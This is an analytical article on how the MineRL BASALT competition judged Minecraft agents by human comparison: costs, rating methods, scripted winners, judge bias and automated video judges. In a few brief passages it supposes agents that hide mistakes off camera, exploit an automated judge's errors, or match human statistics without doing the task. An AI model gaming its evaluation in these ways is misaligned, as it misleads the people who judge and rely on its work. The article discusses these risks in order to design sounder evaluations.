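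Using software to classify the written justifications as positive, neutral or negative added little. Justifications were positive in 92 percent of comparisons involving either human, 74 percent for GoUp, 66 percent for UniTeam, 65 percent for the baseline and 63 percent for the random agent. None of the differences among the four programs was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, although the TrueSkill scores of GoUp and the random agent were 2.08 apart.

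The likely reason is that a justification explains a choice between two players. When the random agent loses, the judge may write mostly about what the winner did well, and the software counts this praise toward the random agent's figure too. Milani and colleagues suggested another reason, that judges were being polite because they knew the players were competing. The published figures also contain an error. The random agent's justifications are 8 percent negative in one table and 28 percent in another, apparently because the neutral and negative columns were swapped.

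### What the score rewarded

BASALT's purpose was to encourage research on learning from human feedback, but the score measured only how well agents did the tasks. GoUp won in 2022 with a mixture of machine learning and hand-written scripts. The team noticed that all four tasks required the agent to walk around, find a target such as a cave or a flat piece of ground, and then do something there. It trained image detectors to recognize the targets and wrote scripts for much of the rest. To build a house, for example, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors.

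KAIROS had won the year before in a similar way. Its members labeled 81,888 images to train a classifier that recognized situations such as being inside a cave, and wrote rules for what to do in each one. In 2022, the team followed the competition's aim closely. Its new agent learned by imitating demonstrations. People also compared pairs of videos of the agent's behavior, much as the judges compared agents, and it learned from their choices. It came ninth of the eleven teams in the table, with a score of −0.36, slightly below the baseline.

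The other teams and the available tools had also changed, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods. But learning from comparisons between clips had not helped the 2021 winners either. NotYourRL trained a model to predict which of two clips was better, using automatic rules instead of human judges because it had little time. The model was right more than 80 percent of the time, but training on its predictions did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left this step out of its final entry.

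Shah and colleagues had hoped that scoring teams on four different tasks would favor general methods over scripts written for each task. Four tasks were too few, especially since everyone knew them in advance and they shared a common structure. Writing four sets of scripts was still easier than making an agent learn the tasks from feedback.

AIcrowd's 2022 rules specifically permitted hard-coded movement and computer vision. Milani and colleagues argued that banning scripts would take a lot of work to enforce and require constant decisions about which methods crossed the line. They preferred to reward interesting research separately.

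The prize money for creative methods grew from a single $500 prize in 2021 to $5,000 in 2022, a quarter of the main prize fund. Five advisors each read about the teams' methods, watched their agents and chose a winner. They could look at the scores but generally preferred elegant and ambitious methods, even when the results were poor. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each and KAIROS one. KABasalt, which had also tried to learn from preferences, had finished last of the eleven teams.

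The organizers could not write a formula for valuable research, so they asked people to judge it, as they had with the waterfalls. This kept the main score simple, but most of the prize money went to the teams that won on the four tasks. For future contests, Milani and colleagues recommended giving teams a variety of working examples of the intended methods to make those methods easier to try.

### When the judges' bias matters

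Shah and colleagues thought biased judges were harmless in a contest because teams should aim for the judges' approval. That is reasonable only if teams can find out what the judges like. The proposal relied on the public leaderboard to show them, but in 2021 the leaderboard was unreliable and most of its judges were not the contractors who decided the prizes. In 2022 the organizers graded agents for the leaderboard themselves, while Mechanical Turk workers decided the final ranking. Teams could read the task descriptions, but they had little chance to learn how the final judges' preferences differed from the organizers'.

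In the abstract for *Competition results and highlights*, a NeurIPS 2022 session, the organizers listed surprising decisions by the judges among the highlights but gave no examples.

BuildVillageHouse shows why Shah and colleagues made an exception for real applications. Judges saw only what the agent saw, so a house with a missing back wall could look complete if the agent never walked around it. The task instructions called for a tour of every wall and the roof, which helped, but judges still couldn't see damage the agent had done to the village off camera. An agent that hid its mistakes could win the contest, but a missing wall would matter to someone who had to live in the house.

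The same concern applies to the 2022 answers now that they are public. In the *BEDD* paper, Milani and colleagues proposed using them to train reward models, which predict what people prefer and can be used to train agents. Those agents would learn the judges' mistakes as well as their sound judgments. Milani and colleagues collected no demographic information about the judges, partly to protect their privacy, and acknowledged missing a chance to study how the judges' backgrounds affected their answers.

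## The cost of human judging and attempts to reduce it

### Time and money

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues expected judging to cost about $100 per submission and take two weeks. They planned to have scores by October 29, retrain the top agents, and announce the winners on November 12. But they didn't announce the winners until about a week before the competition's conference session on December 9, so the process took about seven weeks instead of four. It took longer even though fewer teams had entered than expected and none of the top agents needed human feedback during retraining. Shah and colleagues advised future organizers to allow three months, even with better-tested software.

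The 2022 judging also finished after the NeurIPS conference. Judges worked from November 2022 to January 2023, so the organizers had only preliminary results for their conference session.

The 2021 retrospective doesn't give the final cost of judging, but in the *BEDD* paper Milani and colleagues put the cost of the 2022 comparisons at $14,849.16, slightly more than the $14,000 in prizes for the top three teams. This paid for 3,049 valid comparisons and about 273 hours of work, or $4.87 per valid comparison and about $870 for each of the 17 contestants.

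That looks like almost nine times the $100 in the proposal, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Teams in 2021 submitted a separate agent for each task. If "submission" meant one of these agents, the comparable 2022 figure is about $220.

The organizers also paid a much higher hourly wage than they intended. They expected each answer to take 15 minutes and wanted to pay $15 an hour, so they offered $3.75 per answer. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, which a short trial would have revealed, and earned almost $44 an hour. At the intended wage, each answer would have cost $1.28 and the same budget would have bought nearly three times as many, although the lower pay might have attracted less careful workers.

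Judges spent an average of 375 seconds on a pair of house-building videos and 300 seconds on a pair of cave searches, although a house-building attempt could last nine minutes longer than a cave search. Many agents may have ended their attempts early, or judges may have skipped ahead. The videos are in the public dataset, so anyone could compare their lengths with these times.

Judges spent some of their time on the detailed questions. Each comparison produced about nine answers, including the overall verdict, so each answer cost about 53 cents. A shorter form would have been cheaper but would have given teams less information about what went wrong. The total cost excludes the organizers' time, including the time spent reading more than 114,000 words of justifications.

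### How the cost grows with the number of agents

Seventeen contestants form 136 possible pairs on each task, or 544 across all four. The judges therefore gave an average of 5.6 answers per pair, of which only about 3.5 named a winner.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The 2022 rules published by AIcrowd allowed up to 50 teams into the first round of judging. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs per task, so collecting 5.6 answers per pair across the four tasks would require about 27,500 comparisons and cost about $134,000.

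TrueSkill avoids most of this cost because it can rank two agents that were never compared directly by using their results against other opponents. Each agent needs enough comparisons, but not with every other agent, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The average 2022 contestant appeared in 359 comparisons across the four tasks. At that rate, 50 agents would need about 9,000 comparisons, costing about $44,000.

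Choosing informative pairs can reduce the total further by avoiding obvious mismatches. This probably saved little in 2022, when the server seems to have spread comparisons fairly evenly.

Eliminating weak agents early could save more. If all 50 agents appear in 90 comparisons each and only the top 20 continue to 359, the evaluation takes about 4,900 comparisons and costs about $24,000. However, each agent's first-round rating is about twice as uncertain because it rests on a quarter as many comparisons. The first round could easily eliminate an agent that belongs in 18th place, but it is very unlikely to eliminate a contender for first. The actual savings in 2022 are unclear because the released comparisons cover only 13 teams, fewer than the 20 allowed into the second round.

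### Feedback while teams were developing their agents

BASALT had no reward function, so teams could not check a score after every change to their agents. Paying judges to provide such scores was unrealistic. At the proposal's estimate of $100 per submission, judging all 271 submissions in 2021 would have cost $27,100, more than twice the $12,000 available for prizes.

The organizers relied on unpaid judges for the 2021 public leaderboard. Shah and colleagues planned to require participants to compare other teams' agents with every submission after their first. They estimated that the comparisons would take one or two hours for a new set of four agents. They also hoped to recruit Minecraft players from outside the contest.

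To encourage people to help, AIcrowd ran a lottery with five $100 prizes, in which every comparison counted as an entry. The prize money was fixed, so the average payout per comparison fell as the number of entries rose. With 1,000 entries, it would have been 50 cents, compared with the $3.75 paid in 2022. The lottery's winners included members of obsidian and NotYourRL, which finished second and third in the contest, so at least some of the judges were competitors.

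The public leaderboard never received enough comparisons to be reliable. Shah and colleagues reported that its ranking was completely different from the final ranking, and they advised future organizers to make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

The organizers suspected that poor feedback was one reason BASALT received so few submissions. It received 271 from about 300 registered participants, while MineRL Diamond, which had a reward function, received 1,190 from about 450. Other likely causes included a submission system that was hard to use and the difficulty of even the easiest task.

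In 2022 the organizers graded submissions themselves. Under AIcrowd's rules, they would watch one recording and mark it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent, 2 the baseline and 5 human level. A submission's score was its average mark over the four tasks.

Giving each submission a mark was much faster than collecting comparisons, and the mark didn't depend on who else had entered. But the scale was too coarse to show small improvements. Most of the teams in the final table scored close to the baseline, so they would have received marks of about 2. A single recording could also be misleading if the agent happened to start near a cave.

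The organizers added an introductory contest, scored automatically, in which agents had to obtain a diamond shovel. Milani and colleagues thought this contest partly explained why the number of submissions nearly doubled in 2022. It helped participants learn to use the software, but they couldn't use its score to check whether their agents were improving at the human-judged tasks, such as making a waterfall.

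Teams can also compare simple statistics about their agents' play with those of human players. In the *BEDD* demonstrations, people took an average of 60 seconds to find a cave and 391 seconds to build a house. They clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times per house. An agent that never clicks it cannot have built anything. But Milani and colleagues warned against training agents to match these numbers, because an agent could click 180 times without building a house.

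### Reusing the 2022 comparisons

*BEDD* was designed to spare researchers from repeating the whole evaluation. They can run a new agent in the published test worlds and have people compare its videos with stored recordings of the 17 earlier contestants. People's earlier answers still determine how those contestants rank against each other, so new comparisons are needed only to place the new agent among them. Milani and colleagues also released the web page and server code for collecting the answers.

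Giving a new agent as many comparisons as the average 2022 contestant received would take 359 new comparisons and cost about $1,750. This is twice the 2022 cost of $870 per contestant, because each comparison then helped rate two contestants instead of one. It is less than an eighth of the original total cost, and at the intended wage of $15 an hour it would be closer to $460.

The new judges may have different standards from the old ones. Having them rejudge some of the stored pairs would help show whether they do, and would also provide the missing measurement of how often two judges agree.

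The stored opponents will also become less useful as agents improve. No contestant scored between GoUp, the best program, and the two humans. An agent in that gap would predictably beat almost every program and lose to both humans, so the results would provide little information about its exact position. Researchers would need to add stronger agents to the collection.

Another problem is that researchers can now tune their agents to the published test worlds. Milani and colleagues acknowledged that people might overfit to the benchmark and mistake this for progress.

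Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, reused the BASALT tasks but measured success rates instead of collecting human comparisons and calculating TrueSkill ratings. Their agent, Mirror, uses a video model to predict what successful play would look like and learns which actions produce it. Mirror found a cave in 82 percent of attempts and succeeded at the waterfall task in 36 percent, but never completed either village task.

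Every agent's success rate is a multiple of one eleventh, and the *BEDD* paper lists eleven test worlds per task, so the researchers probably ran each agent once in each world. If so, Mirror's lead over UniTeam on FindCave, 82 percent to 64 percent, was nine successes to seven.

Some of the 2022 contestants appear in both evaluations, so their success rates can be compared with the judges' scores. The baseline may not be exactly the same agent in both.

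| Agent | FindCave: success rate | FindCave: judges' score | House: success rate | House: judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 1.94 and 2.52 | 100% | 2.28 and 2.34 |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0.56 | 0% | 0.04 |
| GoUp | 36% | 0.31 | 91% | 1.11 |
| KAIROS | 27% | −0.35 | 0% | −0.36 |
| Behavioral cloning | 27% | −0.43 | 0% | −0.42 |

On FindCave, success rates and human judgments put the agents in nearly the same order, which makes sense because an agent mostly either finds a cave or doesn't. On BuildVillageHouse, GoUp's success rate was almost as high as the humans', but the judges' score for it was less than halfway from zero to the average human's. A success rate is an easy way to find out whether an agent can build a house at all, but it misses most of the difference between GoUp's houses and a person's.

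An agent's measured success on MakeWaterfall also depends heavily on whether it only has to create a waterfall or must also take a picture of it. The judges in 2022 reported that GoUp created waterfalls at nearly the human rate, while Ryu and colleagues gave it a success rate of only 36 percent, against 100 percent for the humans. They noted that it sometimes placed the water and then froze underwater.

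### Automated judges

Another way to save money is to evaluate the videos with a model. Milani and colleagues proposed this for quick feedback during development, but their benchmark rules still require people for the final evaluation.

The most relevant test is in *MCU*, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model that can process images as well as text, to judge Minecraft videos. For each task, GPT-4o first wrote criteria for six aspects of play, such as progress, efficiency and creativity. It then looked at every 30th frame, cited evidence from those frames, and rated each aspect on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "excellent". At that sampling rate, it would have to process 480 images for a full-length BASALT house-building video.

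The researchers collected 500 recordings of agents and people on 60 tasks and asked 20 expert players to judge them. When the experts compared two recordings, they could choose either one, call a tie, or say both were bad. The researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner and checked whether GPT-4o had scored the winner higher.

The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which reaches 100 when every prediction is correct. GPT-4o averaged 84 for overall progress. It scored 100 on survival and exploration tasks and 85 on building, but only 62 on crafting, where small details matter. The paper's headline figure of 91.5 percent agreement is the average F1 score across the six aspects. The overall progress score of 84 is closer to BASALT's question about which player did better overall.

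Leaving out the ties made the test easier. BASALT's judges often called a draw, so a model that replaced them would have to recognize when neither agent was better. GPT-4o's results for creativity also depended heavily on the format. It scored 100 on the pairs with a clear winner, but its marks for individual recordings had a correlation of 0.63 with people's. The correlation between two people's marks was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

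On a sample of 30 recordings, GPT-4o was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human judges. Marking recordings individually instead of comparing them in pairs also reduces the number of judgments. If each 2022 contestant were recorded once in each of ten worlds per task, a model would need to mark 680 recordings, compared with 3,049 pairs.

*BrowserArena* (2025) tested models as judges and allowed ties. People compared pairs of agents browsing the web, and two models were then given the same choice for 25 tasks. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 68 percent of the time and o4-mini 58 percent. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79 percent when it saw only a text log of what the agents did, and fell to 48 percent when it saw only animated screen recordings. The 48 percent figure is the most worrying for BASALT, where judges see only video. However, the sample was small and both models are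 now old.

Researchers have since tested automated judges on other kinds of game videos. In *SWE-Game* (2026), coding agents built video games, and people checked 1,200 statements about whether particular features worked. A model that watched videos of the games had an accuracy of about 78 percent, giving equal weight to working and defective features. Programs that ran the games and tested the features reached 93 percent. The model was better at judging appearance, and its scores for 200 clips had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores.

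For BASALT, this suggests using hidden game data to check facts, such as whether a pen contains two animals of the same kind, and a model to judge how a house looks.

Agreement with human ratings also varies by model. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people rated players' progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Any two of them were within one level of each other 93 percent of the time. Two versions of the model Qwen3.5 were within one level of a person's rating 90 and 92 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 81 percent for two other models. Being within one level out of five is a lenient test, but the agreement between people provides a benchmark for the models.

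Automated judges seem better at ranking agents than at marking single attempts. *GameAnything* (2026) tested a judge on 40 games built by six AI models. Its marks differed from people's by an average of 8.8 points out of 100, yet it ranked the six models in the same order as people did. When three other judges scored the same evidence, each one's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, which for six models is equivalent to swapping two neighbors. Such a judge could support a useful public leaderboard, but a developer who wants to know whether today's agent is slightly better than yesterday's would need to average its marks over many recordings.

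All five groups checked their judges against new human labels instead of the *BEDD* answers. *MCU* discusses *BEDD* only as related work and criticizes its use of human ratings as hard to scale. Yet someone would need those ratings to test an automated judge for BASALT. A researcher could show a current model the 3,049 stored pairs and count how often its answer, including draws, matched the human answer. Having three more people judge 200 of the pairs would cost about $2,900 at 2022 prices and show how much agreement to expect.

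Even a model that passed this test could become a less reliable judge if teams used its scores as a reward function. Having people do the final evaluation limits this problem, because an agent that only exploits the model's errors would lose.

### What more votes would fix

Some websites rank chatbots by public vote and collect far more comparisons than BASALT could. Their visitors often compare answers to questions they wanted to ask anyway, while BASALT's volunteers had to spend several minutes watching other people's agents for a lottery ticket.

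More comparisons would reduce random error, but slowly, because halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many. In 2021, KAIROS finished 0.12 ahead of NotYourRL, with an uncertainty of about 0.5 in the difference. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.06, half the lead, would take about 70 times as many comparisons. For a contest the size of 2022's, this would cost about $1 million at the same price per answer.

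Much of the money spent on judging would be wasted if judges kept watching the same recordings. Running the agents in more worlds would fix this without extra judging, since each comparison could use a new pair of videos. The organizers would need only more computing time and more gameplay from the human experts.

Other problems would remain however many people voted. More judges would reduce random error in the scores, but not a bias the judges shared. Judges still couldn't see what happened off camera, and nobody could compare scores from different years.

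Opening the vote to everyone could also make the answers worse. In 2022 the organizers rejected about 12 percent of answers even though they had screened the workers and paid them well. Anonymous volunteers would be harder to check, and some might have an agent in the contest.
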